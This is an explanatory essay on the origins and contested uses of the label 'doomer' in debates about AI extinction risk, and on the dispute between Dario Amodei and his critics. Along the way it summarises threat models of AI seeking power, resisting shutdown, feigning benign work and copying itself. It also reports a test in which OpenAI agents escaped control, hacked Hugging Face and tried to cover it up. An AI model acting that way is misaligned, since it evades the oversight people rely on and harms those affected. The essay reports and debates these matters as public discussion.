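# The "doomer" label: why some AI risk advocates reject it and others adopt it

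## What "doomer" means and where the word came from

In arguments about artificial intelligence, a "doomer" is someone who supposedly believes that AI is likely or certain to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Opponents use the word more than the people it describes do, mostly to mock them. "Doomerism" is the corresponding outlook, though some speakers use it to mean serious concern and others to mean fatalism. People labeled doomers usually call their subject existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. "AI risk advocate" is a neutral name for someone who argues in public that AI poses such a risk and that somebody should act on it.

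### From oil forums to AI

Merriam-Webster's *doomer* entry gives two older senses, a judge who pronounces sentence and a foreteller of bad fates, and illustrates the second with a line from a late sixteenth-century play by Robert Greene. The modern sense developed on internet forums about peak oil, the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and starts to fall. Barry Popik, who collects early uses of American words, found it in a post from 23 February 2005 on one of these forums, and only rarely before that year. The post listed the forum's most influential members and invited everyone to grade them as optimists, moderates or doomers. An optimist expected no effects from peak oil, a moderate expected serious but survivable effects, and a doomer thought it was all over for the human race. The word had reached newspapers by March 2008, when The Globe and Mail of Toronto reported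 on peak-oil doomers, including Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself one and advised readers to adapt their homes and think twice about having children.

Forum members already disagreed about whether a doomer had to have given up. In March 2005 one of them refused to let another poster, the author of a book and hundreds of posts, claim the title, on the ground that nobody who thought all effort futile would go to so much trouble. The pseudonymous writer of Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) took the opposite line. There were fatalists, who saw no point in doing anything, and "powerdowners", who wanted a managed retreat to farming life, and what they had in common was a belief that the end of modern life was inevitable. (The same writer compared the movement to a doomsday cult.)

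People in the peak oil movement also argued about the label, and they made nearly all the arguments that later appeared in the dispute over AI. Toby Hemenway, a writer on gardening and ecology, wrote in Resilience's *The origins of peak oil doomerism* (2006) that people in the movement "chafe at the label of doomer", but that many of them did have an apocalyptic bent. A year later Kurt Cobb, also on Resilience, called the word "clearly derogatory" and proposed "peak oil activist" instead. He granted that some people adopted it proudly, but doubted that it gave them any credibility.

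In September 2018, users of the anonymous message board 4chan began posting a cartoon called the Doomer, a man in his twenties who wore a dark beanie, smoked, and had given up on life. He was a new version of Wojak, a crudely drawn man whom they had been reworking to mock various groups, with names modelled on "boomer". Merriam-Webster says "boomer" and "Zoomer" probably influenced the present use of "doomer", which may be part of why the word sounds like a put-down even to people who have never seen the cartoon.

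"Doomer" became more critical in debates about climate change, where people trying to cut emissions used it for someone who shared their worry but had given up. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay introduced "doomer" to readers who had never visited a peak-oil forum. Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability, made a similar case in *Deep Adaptation*, a self-published paper downloaded more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected that this kind of framing leads to the same inaction as outright denial.

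The word entered AI debates through another forum, LessWrong. It is the main meeting place of the rationalist community, a loose network of people who care about reasoning well, and it hosted much of the early argument about AI extinction risk. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, originally to speed up AI development. He soon came to think that powerful AI would be deadly by default. MIRI spent years on the theory of making it safe, and now campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

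On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong saying that humanity was not going to solve the problem and should try to die with dignity. Posting it on April Fools' Day gave him some deniability. Later that month a newcomer asked the forum for the best arguments that humanity was as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky and others seemed to believe. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.) The answers thoroughly frightened the newcomer, who then started a second thread, *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI*. One reply in it refers to "the AI doomer side" and to the bad reputation of "doomerism".

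That is about the earliest anyone can currently date the word in its AI sense, and the date is uncertain because the thread is from April 2022 but the reply itself is undated. The writer used both words without explaining them, so earlier uses probably exist. The writer was an opponent who attributed doomerism's bad reputation largely to its arguments being longer, more complex and more exciting than the other side's. The writer also thought that when elaborate mathematics contradicts a reliable rule of thumb, the mathematics probably contains an error.

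Opponents who wanted AI built as fast as possible soon had their own label, effective accelerationism. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates its earliest known mention to 31 May and 1 June 2022. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, said in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that accelerationists were among those doing most to drive talk of doomerism, and that using the word had become a way to show which group one belonged to.

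OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile chronology of what it calls the AI panic, the first wave of articles dealt with copyright and homework, and the mood turned in February 2023, after the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By April the word "doomer" was in wide use. It had been in general circulation for a few weeks at most, and people were already unsure whom it covered. On April 4 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recommended a blog post on why AI "doomerism" was "ill-conceived". Five days later a newsletter post, Proof In Progress' *Doomerism Marketing is dangerous too!* (2023), called the critics of ChatGPT "AI doomers" in a parenthesis, as if readers already knew the phrase. The post also named Timnit Gebru, one of the sharpest critics of extinction talk, alongside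 Yudkowsky as a leader of the AI alignment community, the people who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

### Why some people expect extinction

The argument behind all this begins with the fact that AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence, and it does not assume that the machine would be evil. Engineers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, but good scores are compatible with many different goals, including some that nobody intended.

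A very capable system pursuing almost any goal will get further if it stays switched on, controls more computers and energy, and nobody can interfere. These become intermediate aims even when the final goal is harmless, which theorists call instrumental convergence. People are obstacles to these aims because they can switch the system off and they need the same resources. If the system is also much better than people at science and strategy, people lose, perhaps to an engineered plague, or perhaps only because the system is indifferent to them and puts the planet to some other use. If everyone is dead, nobody can learn from the mistake and try again, which is why advocates do not trust the trial and error that made aircraft safe.

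Critics dispute most of these links. Commenters in the second LessWrong thread doubted that high intelligence has to come with goals. They also pointed out that intelligence can't replace data, so a system trying to build deadly nanomachines would need a laboratory and time. Others thought computing power was too scarce for any sudden leap. The most familiar objection is that somebody would just turn the AI off. Sean Goedecke, a software blogger, finds this implausible, because an AI able to build a super-plague could also pretend it was curing cancer, or copy itself to a data centre elsewhere. His answer works only if nobody stopped the AI before it became that capable, which leaves the question of whether people would recognise the danger in time.

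Experts disagree about the risk from AI. AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* cites a report that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, puts the chance of catastrophe above 50%. It also cites a report in which Yann LeCun, who shared that award, dismisses worries about an existential threat as "complete B.S."

The mildest view that gets someone called a doomer is that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement to that effect in May 2023. Its signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (the third winner of that Turing Award), and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gives no probability or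 date and proposes no policy, so someone could sign it while thinking the chance of extinction is one in fifty and while building the technology for a living.

### Plausible, probable, inevitable

The most useful sorting of these views is AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, from a site whose staff and volunteers are themselves worried about AI. It separates three beliefs that can attract the label:

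- Extinction is plausible enough to deserve attention, and some sacrifice to prevent it.
- Extinction is highly probable, though still worth trying to avoid.
- Extinction is inevitable, and trying to prevent it is pointless.

Bengio, Altman and the other signatories hold at least the "plausible" view. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold the "probable" one. The figure above puts Hinton near the border between the two. A person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom). As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, some people mean literal extinction by "doom" and others mean something broader, so two people who give the same number may be predicting different outcomes.

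Hardly anyone prominent in the AI debate thinks doom is inevitable, though that is what "climate doomer" ordinarily means. AISafety.info reports that such fatalism is uncommon but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that a climate fatalist can point to carbon already in the air, while nobody has yet built superintelligence, and the danger won't arise if nobody ever does. Yudkowsky and Soares put that condition in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A count of public advocates will also miss any silent fatalists, because people earn the label by campaigning, and those who are sure that campaigning is useless mostly don't do it.

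The best evidence for calling doomers fatalists is their bleak tone. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reported that doomers were tilting towards "a sort of fatalism". In it, Soares said that "we've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the companies "still have no plan" to keep control of what they were building. But Soares went on campaigning for a halt, and it makes little sense to complain about a missing plan unless a plan could help. The headline of Yudkowsky's "dignity" essay also sounds like surrender, but he measures dignity by how much a person improves humanity's odds of survival, so his advice is to keep working to improve those odds.

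Merriam-Webster defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, often one who believes that efforts to solve the problem are futile. One of its example sentences, from Ars Technica, is about an AI regulation bill that the California legislator Scott Wiener proposed in 2024 and its prominent backers, whom critics labelled "AI doomers". Bengio was one of those backers. He never said that action was futile; he thought that catastrophe was plausible and that regulation would lower the odds. But a reader who knows the word from the climate debate, or has just looked it up, would take "doomer" to mean that Bengio thinks we are finished whatever we do. His support for the bill would then look confused or insincere, and the reader would naturally ask why he bothers.

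Journalists also disagree about how broadly the word applies. TechTarget reserves "AI doomerism" for a particularly extreme subset of people who worry about existential risk, such as Yudkowsky. In his introduction to the interviews in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the journalist Garrison Lovely applies "AI doomer" to a community of researchers and policy experts who think AI could get so good that it turns out badly. His interviewees include Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The difference began to matter more in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon exposed millions of people to researchers' estimates of the odds of extinction. Those estimates were 10%, 20% or higher, so they included some from researchers who think the world will probably survive.

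Many so-called doomers are optimistic about progress and make an exception for AI, according to AISafety.info. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has spent time among AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget that a key point of agreement there was that generative AI holds both incredible promise and incredible peril. Some uses of the word nevertheless suggest pessimism about technology in general. The online dictionary legost.in gives "techno-pessimist", particularly about AI, as one meaning of *doomer*, and the LessWrong commenter of 2022 placed doomers in a long line of people who had wanted to ban the printing press. A person's estimate of the danger also doesn't determine what they want done about it. Altman and Bengio signed the same sentence about extinction, but Altman runs a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

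## Why many advocates object to the word

Most people called doomers would describe themselves differently. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published Garrison Lovely's interviews with 20 people who study AI safety or campaign for it, under a headline that called them doomers. In his introduction to the interviews in Obsolete, Lovely acknowledges that many in this community would rather call themselves AI safety advocates than literal doomsayers.

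Part of their complaint is that the word is rude, which it usually is. But several of the objections would stand even if everybody used it kindly. A LessWrong user set out most of these in a post arguing that the word makes people think less clearly, and other users disputed them in the comments. (One wondered why anybody would post such a thing on LessWrong, when the people saying "doomer" were on Twitter.)

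### Beliefs and identities

The word "doomer" describes a kind of person rather than a belief about the future. Evidence could change someone's belief that AI will probably kill everyone, but people defend their identity more stubbornly than their opinions. The LessWrong post took this point from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argued that discussions of politics and religion go nowhere because both become part of people's identity. He advised letting as few things as possible into one's identity.

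If that is right, the harm affects both camps. Calling some people doomers makes everyone else a non-doomer, and anyone who changes their mind has to face friends who haven't. The LessWrong user admitted to having put social pressure on someone by reacting with surprise to their unexpected p(doom).

Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, describes the same pull on someone outside the camp. He is upbeat by temperament, likes markets, and thinks technology has made life enormously better. He finds himself drawn to a belief about AI by "the type of guy I'd be" if he held it. He sees himself as the Unabomber's opposite and would like his views on AI to fit that image. His subtitle gives his objection to choosing beliefs this way: "The world doesn't react to the vibes we want to give off."

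In Masley's case, at least, identity influenced his beliefs about AI, but nobody had to call him anything for that to happen. He pictured the sort of person who holds a view and asked himself whether he wanted to be one. An unflattering name presumably makes that person easier to picture, and 4chan's cartoon of the smoker in the beanie provides a ready-made image. But people would still be tempted to judge views this way if everyone stopped saying "doomer".

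Some advocates have also changed their views despite the label. Most of the people Lovely interviewed told him that, over the previous year, they had come to expect dangerous systems slightly later. One of them, the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish, thanked God for the extra time. After more than two years of being called doomers, they had moved in the direction their critics would have wanted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone can expect dangerous systems later and still be just as convinced of the danger, which is the belief an identity would protect.

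The LessWrong user also doubted that reclaiming the word would help much, because of the same worry about identity. Some people call members of the rationalist community "rats", perhaps originally as an insult or perhaps just to save syllables, and the name now carries little sting. "Doomer" might lose its sting too, but people who used the label would still have a camp to belong to and a reputation for consistency to maintain.

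One commenter, who also disliked the word and thought people used it to dismiss a whole argument, replied that all this is true of almost every name for a group of people. The LessWrong user answered that people chose the names "rationalist" and "effective altruist" for themselves, and that those names describe broad outlooks which change slowly. The chance that AI causes extinction is a much narrower question, on which evidence is still coming in, and people should be able to change their answer without having to leave a group. That seems right to me about forecasts, but it fits campaigners less well, because someone who has spent years lobbying for a halt has joined a movement.

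### Camps

Friends tend to hold similar beliefs, so people who are pessimistic about AI and people who are optimistic about it already form separate groups. A label like "doomer" makes those groups easy to identify. Discussion then shifts from whether a claim is true to which side the speaker is on, and it is much easier to dismiss a person than an argument.

One commenter blamed social media instead, arguing that sites where users share posts with their followers produce tribes whatever words people use, so dropping one word would make a negligible difference. The word's history counts against the strong version of this claim, because the peak-oil forum post that invited everyone to pick out the doomers appeared a year before Twitter existed.

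Statements about AI can be classified without labeling the people who make them. *VET* (Morris, 2026) sorts public discourse about AI by its valence, effectiveness and trajectory, and uses these to compare four common narratives: AI Hype, AI Doom, AI Denial and AI Normalcy. Under this scheme, a chief executive who both warns of extinction and promises abundance has voiced two narratives, and nobody has to assign him to a camp.

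Advocates have also done damage by insulting their opponents. Andrew Critch, who has worked on reducing AI risk for more than a decade, thinks that Yann LeCun used to offer thoughtful opinions about AI, but that his arguments got much worse after a number of AI safety experts treated him very rudely. This is a guess about LeCun's motives, but if it is correct, people who insult their opponents can end up facing worse arguments from them.

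### A name that outsiders chose

In the AI debate, the label came mostly from the advocates' opponents. A LessWrong user thought people should be cautious about giving a group a name its members didn't choose and mostly haven't adopted, since this would look plainly hostile in many other settings.

Not everyone who says "doomer" means it as an insult, however. Another LessWrong user reported that people at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and at Constellation, a shared workspace in Berkeley, used it quite commonly and often without malice, to refer to a real cluster of views. This surprised a commenter who knew the word from Twitter, where it was mostly a put-down. The LessWrong user replied that it is still better to avoid a word that some people use as an insult, even if you don't. Doing so is ordinary politeness, and easy if another word is available. One commenter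 complained that there was no other word, and preferred being rude to being inaccurate.

Yudkowsky instead asked publicly, around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, for a word for the other side that would be as short and catchy as "doomer" and imply exactly as much respect. The joke relies on readers knowing that "doomer" implies little respect, so he evidently heard the word as a put-down. But he was asking for a second label, not for people to stop using the first, and a second label would not address concerns about identities and camps.

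### Who counts as one

The LessWrong user had assumed that a doomer was someone with a p(doom) of about 80% or more, then asked a few people at a party how they defined the word. Under some definitions, 5% was enough if the person thought AI was a big problem. Another covered only a particular set of researchers around MIRI, such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Evan Hubinger.

A few guests at a party can't establish how the public uses a word, but the differences between their definitions matter. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate makes him a doomer by the 5% standard but apparently not by the 80% standard. He also counts as one by association with MIRI.

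Other writers use the word in still other ways. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, applies it in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* to people who say that AGI is near. He accuses them of adding to the hype in Washington, and suggests that this hype helps explain the government's aggressive treatment of Anthropic. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quote a passage from *The AI Con* that pairs doomers with boosters. Both supposedly believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the result will be "ultimately beneficial, if we play our cards right". This definition excludes Yudkowsky and Soares, the two most famous doomers, who can hardly think the development of superintelligence is inevitable, since they want the world to stop building it.

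The word can be useful for referring to several beliefs at once. One commenter on LessWrong used it for people who have a high p(doom), expect a fast takeoff, and expect the resulting AI to be a highly rational agent. In a fast takeoff, AI has little effect on the world until it is already powerful enough to be very dangerous. These beliefs often go together, and "AI pessimist" covers only the high p(doom). But a listener who hears "doomer" can't know that the speaker means this particular combination.

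Politicians and officials can benefit from the confusion, whether or not they intend to. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people who had expected a big step towards AGI. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said much the same about the notion of imminent AGI. But Stuart Russell told Lovely that the case for worry "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that AGI would be a huge deal if it were possible at any time in the next 30 years.

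A disappointing product is some evidence against people who think AGI is imminent, but hardly any against people who think AGI would be dangerous whenever it arrived. Because "doomer" can mean either group, Sacks could refute the first and leave his audience thinking he had refuted the second. In fairness to him, the groups overlap. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Lovely's interviewees, was lead author on the forecast "AI 2027", whose title suggests that AGI is near.

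### Probability and policy

AISafety.info objects that "doomer" tends to conflate a person's estimate of the danger with the policy they favour. In 2023, for example, Critch put his p(doom) at about 80%, and he supported most kinds of pause. But he also thought OpenAI had been a net help, and urged people to be kinder to it. Someone who knew only his estimate would probably have guessed wrong about his view of OpenAI.

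The mismatch can go the other way. In *more reactions to if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a roundup of responses to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Peter Wildeford calls himself very optimistic about the future people could create with AGI. He finds the book overconfident and warns about the downsides of shutting down AI development, but he also writes that "if you're not at least a little 'doomer' about this, you're not getting it". Wildeford uses the word for a dose of paranoia that an optimist should have, not for a political programme.

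"Optimist" has the same defect. One LessWrong commenter could be called an optimist for thinking that a treaty against superintelligence was quite achievable. The commenter pointed out that some people who expect AI to wipe out humanity could also be called optimists, because they would welcome that outcome.

A critic can reasonably answer that politics has to deal with groups. People who think extinction is likely do tend to favour strong restrictions, and some of them spend tens of millions of dollars a year on advocacy. Reporters and opponents need some way to refer to that campaign. But "doomer" only tells the reader what the campaign's members fear. Reporters and opponents can instead describe the changes the campaign wants, since those would affect everybody else.

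### The speaker as the problem

Some uses of the word turn a claim about AI into a diagnosis of whoever makes it. The title of Crisis Magazine's *Doomerism is a Spiritual Disease* (2026), a Catholic podcast episode, is a clear example. Its description adds that month's AI scare to a growing list of supposed threats to the world and introduces a discussion of why doomerism is so popular. The list implies an argument that earlier scares came to nothing, so this one probably will too. That argument deserves an answer, and an obvious one is that only people who survived all the earlier scares are around to make it. But calling the belief a disease encourages people to look for its cause and hope the believer recovers, rather than debate whether the belief is true.

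Bender and colleagues take a secular version of the same approach. Their newsletter opens by describing a subculture that believes it is building "a machine god", though they also have arguments and recommend a long list of reading.

A dispute about whether AI is dangerous can become partly a dispute about whether a critic has attacked arguments or people. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, frustrated with the psychologist Steven Pinker's social media posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined, apologised for any inadvertent offence, and denied having made personal attacks. He said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Alexander (2026) replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker's public writing on the subject had been "dishonorable".

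Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an essay on intelligence, consciousness, altruism and rationality, which shows that a critic can talk of doom and still engage with the substance. Its subtitle distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom". The distinction is awkward for the people Lovely interviewed, many of whom would call themselves AI safety advocates, because it gives that name to others and leaves them with the one they dislike.

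A better defence of talking about the speakers is that advocates often ask the public to trust them. Few readers can check a technical argument about superintelligence, so campaigners point to the eminent scientists who are worried. Geoffrey Hinton told Lovely that the biggest change of recent years was that "people who are hard to dismiss" were now saying AI was dangerous. If the speakers' standing is part of the case, their judgment, record and interests are fair subjects. "Doomer" is still a poor way to raise them, because it doesn't identify any particular mistake or conflict of interest.

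Another objection is that the label silences people, since those who expect to be called doomers for voicing a fear may keep it to themselves. This is plausible, and ridicule was certainly common. Early in 2023, people laughed when a reporter asked at a White House briefing about AI killing everyone. By the end of May, after the Center for AI Safety's statement, the subject came up there again and nobody laughed. The word "doomer" had spread in the meantime, so it can't have been the main influence on how people reacted. Hostile readers could also dismiss the statement without using the word. Some called it a marketing strategy, and one called it free publicity for "the worst nerds on earth".

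The events of September 2026 make the strong form of the charge harder to defend. Futrelle reports that Jacob Coxon, on resigning from Anthropic, accused that company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's former colleague Hubinger publicly supported the claim that insiders really do fear extinction. Two more researchers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, then announced that they were leaving for METR, an AI safety organisation, and gave similar warnings. The subject also still came up among family and friends after three years of mockery. Even Bender and colleagues, who regard the matter as overblown, complained that their friends, neighbours and relatives were asking them for reassurance.

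The label may still have silenced some people. Those who spoke up were mostly specialists whose expertise was hard to question, and they spoke after a summer of alarming news. A junior civil servant who decided to say nothing would not appear in the record. To find out, somebody would have to ask people in such jobs whether they had held back and what they feared.

The label may more often put off people who already share the worry. A commenter on the LessWrong post *stop talking about p doom* argued that people may refuse to be called doomers or rationalists and still think AI is risky, and that more varied language would keep them open to the idea. Another commenter refused to identify with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing good as efficiently as possible, because of its association with atheism, but very much wanted to slow AGI down before it killed everyone. People like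 this still voice their concern but won't join, so a movement that needs numbers loses members because of a label.

### "AI risk deniers"

In the comments on the post against "doomer", one user predicted that critics would dismiss the objection by saying that advocates had called them "AI risk deniers" first. When another user asked whether anyone had really done so, the first remembered a big meme about AI risk deniers from an account that campaigns on the subject, and a critic who was furious about it, but couldn't find it again. The claim that advocates started the name-calling therefore rests on that user's memory of a single meme.

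When Yudkowsky asked for an equivalent of "doomer", people proposed "Faithers", "Vroomers", "Sunnysiders" and "AI maniacs", among others. One person suggested "deniers", on the model of climate change. Its defender thought that a neutral observer who heard about a quarrel between doomers and deniers would not find "deniers" the harsher word. An opponent replied that the word implied far more evidence than there was, because climate scientists have trillions of measurements, while the case for AI doom rests on perhaps a hundred data points.

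The defender answered that critics only had to accept that the risk of extinction deserved to be a global priority, not that doom was certain. In the defender's view, an informed person who rejected even the priority claim was being irrational. This makes "denier" easier to defend, but only for a small group. The word would not cover someone who accepted the risk but thought it was 1%, or who accepted it but opposed a pause.

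By September 2026 the phrase had appeared in a headline in The Nation, above Futrelle's article. The article describes how OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and hacked the website of Hugging Face, another technology company. Some 1,200 agents coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, leaving behind tens of thousands of messages. Someone who still insisted that AI agents never escape control would be denying a documented event. But "AI risk" in the headline also covers the extinction that Coxon and Hubinger fear, which nobody can document in advance. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, judged it more than halfway to a full AI takeover. A critic could accept every fact in the investigation and still dispute that judgment.

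Nearly every objection to "doomer" also applies to "AI risk denier". Opponents chose the term, it turns a disputed belief into a kind of person, and listeners can't tell which risk the person denies. "Denier" is worse in one respect, because it implies that the question is settled. Someone who mocks a prediction by calling a person a "doomer" can still admit that the prediction might come true.

It also puts people with opposite policies under one name. Sacks dismissed the doomers and belonged to a camp that worries about overregulation. Bender and colleagues dismiss them too, but Lovely notes that the AI ethics researchers usually associated with such views favour regulation. The subtitle of Futrelle's article contains the advice to "regulate aggressively", and some of the people the headline calls deniers would be allies in that effort.

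## Refusing the label while applying it to others: Dario Amodei and the replies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hates being called a doomer but doesn't object to the word itself. He thinks doomers exist and do harm, but that he isn't one. It isn't hypocritical in itself to think the label fits others but not him. But he leaves the insult as strong as before and directs it at other people, some of whom have replied.

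In 2024, Amodei was already denying that he was a doomer. Briefly's *Meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's outspoken CEO* quotes an essay in which he wrote that people sometimes took him for a pessimist or "doomer" who expected AI to be mostly bad, and that "I don't think that at all". Their impression was understandable, because in 2023 he had signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which is enough to make someone a doomer in the mildest of the word's three senses.

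### The 2025 interview

By the summer of 2025, Amodei had given people more reasons to call him a "doomer". He had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, opposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation, and called for controls on advanced chip exports to China. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), a profile by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, reports that some people saw him as a doomer who wanted to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out competitors.

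Amodei told Kantrowitz that being called a doomer made him very angry, and explained why by describing the death of his father, Riccardo, in 2006 after a long illness. Within about four years, a medical advance raised the cure rate for that illness from 50% to roughly 95%. The death helped persuade Amodei, then a physics student at Princeton, to move into biology. He later moved into AI because he thought biology's problems were too complex for human researchers alone. In the full conversation, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that the people on Twitter who cheered for acceleration and called him a doomer had no moral credibility, because he knew how much harm a few years' delay could do and didn't get the sense that they cared.

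The story is a good answer to anyone who thinks Amodei doesn't care about the benefits of AI. But it has no bearing on whether AI might kill everyone, and plenty of people who expect a catastrophe want the cures too. He seems to have been stung by the accusation that came with the label, that he wanted to slow things down. He said he was warning about the risks so that nobody would have to slow down. But he also said he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot" if models became a few years more advanced while the methods for controlling them stayed the same.

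Kantrowitz also asked about a remark by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. Amodei called this the most outrageous lie he had ever heard. He said he wanted a "race to the top", in which Anthropic published its safety practices and encouraged competitors to copy them. He added that after Anthropic released a policy tying safety measures to the power of its models, people inside other companies found it easier to argue for a similar policy.

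Nvidia complained in response about "lobbying for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from competition. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quoted Anthropic's reply that Amodei had advocated a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic as well. Both companies had money at stake, because export controls cost Nvidia sales and a large AI company can usually afford to comply with rules that would burden a small one. But Huang had made a claim about what Amodei believed, and Nvidia's statement did not cite any remark by Amodei that supported it.

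Late in the conversation Amodei said, "I'm not, but there are doomers out there," meaning people who claim to know that nobody can build AI safely. He had looked at their arguments and found them "gobbledygook". He called their position intellectually and morally unserious, and said the same of executives who opposed all regulation and made personal attacks on anyone worried about safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer and his OpenAI departure* presented this as a criticism of two extremes, which is evidently how he meant it.

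### "Avoid doomerism"

Amodei defined the word in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which is mostly a warning. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should fear from them. Before that, he gives some rules for discussing the risks, the first of which is "avoid doomerism".

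Amodei uses "doomer" for people who believe that doom is inevitable, a belief he calls both false and self-fulfilling, and more generally for people who think about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way". He adds in a footnote that prophecies of salvation are unhelpful for much the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

He then blames such people for a political failure. When worry about AI was at its height in 2023 and 2024, he writes, some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and they demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He says a backlash was inevitable, and the subject became polarised and gridlocked. By 2025 and 2026, the opportunities of AI were driving many political decisions, although the danger was considerably closer.

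Later in the essay, Amodei attributes to the doomers a version of the instrumental convergence argument, in which training on many different tasks teaches an AI to seek power. He objects that they have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. He says they assume a system that single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models absorb a wide range of humanlike characters from the text they learn from. He also thinks that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often tidy stories about them turn out to be wrong. He still believes that a very capable system could become dangerous for some stranger reason, such as concluding that it was playing a video game and had to eliminate all the other players.

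Amodei concludes that AI systems with dangerous aims are not inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He defined a doomer as someone who is certain of doom, but here he also disagrees with people who merely think it likely. Yudkowsky and Soares think it likely, and he could have introduced them that way. A reader who stops at the definition will suppose that anyone much more worried than Amodei must be a fatalist.

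### The replies

In *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, Doom Debates host Liron Shapira went through the essay with Harlan Stewart, a member of MIRI's communications team who was speaking for himself. Stewart put the chance of catastrophe at 75% when Shapira pressed him for a single number. Most of his optimism came from the possibility that people won't build superintelligence. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing," he said. He agreed that telling people nothing could be done would be self-fulfilling, because they would stop trying, but said his side wasn't telling them that.

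Stewart gave a higher figure, over 90%, for the chance of disaster if somebody built superintelligence with current techniques. That condition may explain how the misunderstanding arose. In 2025 Amodei had described doomers as people who see no way to build AI safely, which is fairly close to Stewart's view. His 2026 definition dropped the condition that somebody builds it, so it had doomers predicting disaster whatever anyone does.

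Stewart also complained that Amodei hadn't specified whom he was talking about, so nobody could defend themselves. Shapira thought this was a trick. Amodei had discussed the subject in depth with Yudkowsky and others from MIRI in 2014, so he knew the strongest case for doom, and by naming nobody he could group it with the weakest. That is a guess about his motives. A kinder guess is that the head of a large company didn't want to start a feud. Amodei gives no example of a doomer, but he does name someone on the other side. When he describes the view that AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted, he says in a footnote that he doesn't think it is a straw man, and gives Yann LeCun as an example of someone who, as he understands it, holds that view.

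The charge of religiosity deeply offended Shapira. He granted that some people expect an AI apocalypse for religious reasons, but said Amodei knew perfectly well that the people at MIRI did not. Stewart found it strange that Amodei warned about a backlash while calling people quasi-religious, since that contributes to the backlash. He has a point, because an official who wants to ignore the most worried people can now cite the head of a leading AI company who is worried himself.

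Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of the essay in his long blog review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, but thought Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur, or at least as a personal attack. He argued that anyone who talks plainly about superhuman machines will sound like science fiction, and pointed out that Amodei had opened his own essay with a scene from the film *Contact*. He wrote that the most religious remark he had seen recently came from an opponent of the doomers, the investor Marc Andreessen, who had called AI the philosopher's stone.

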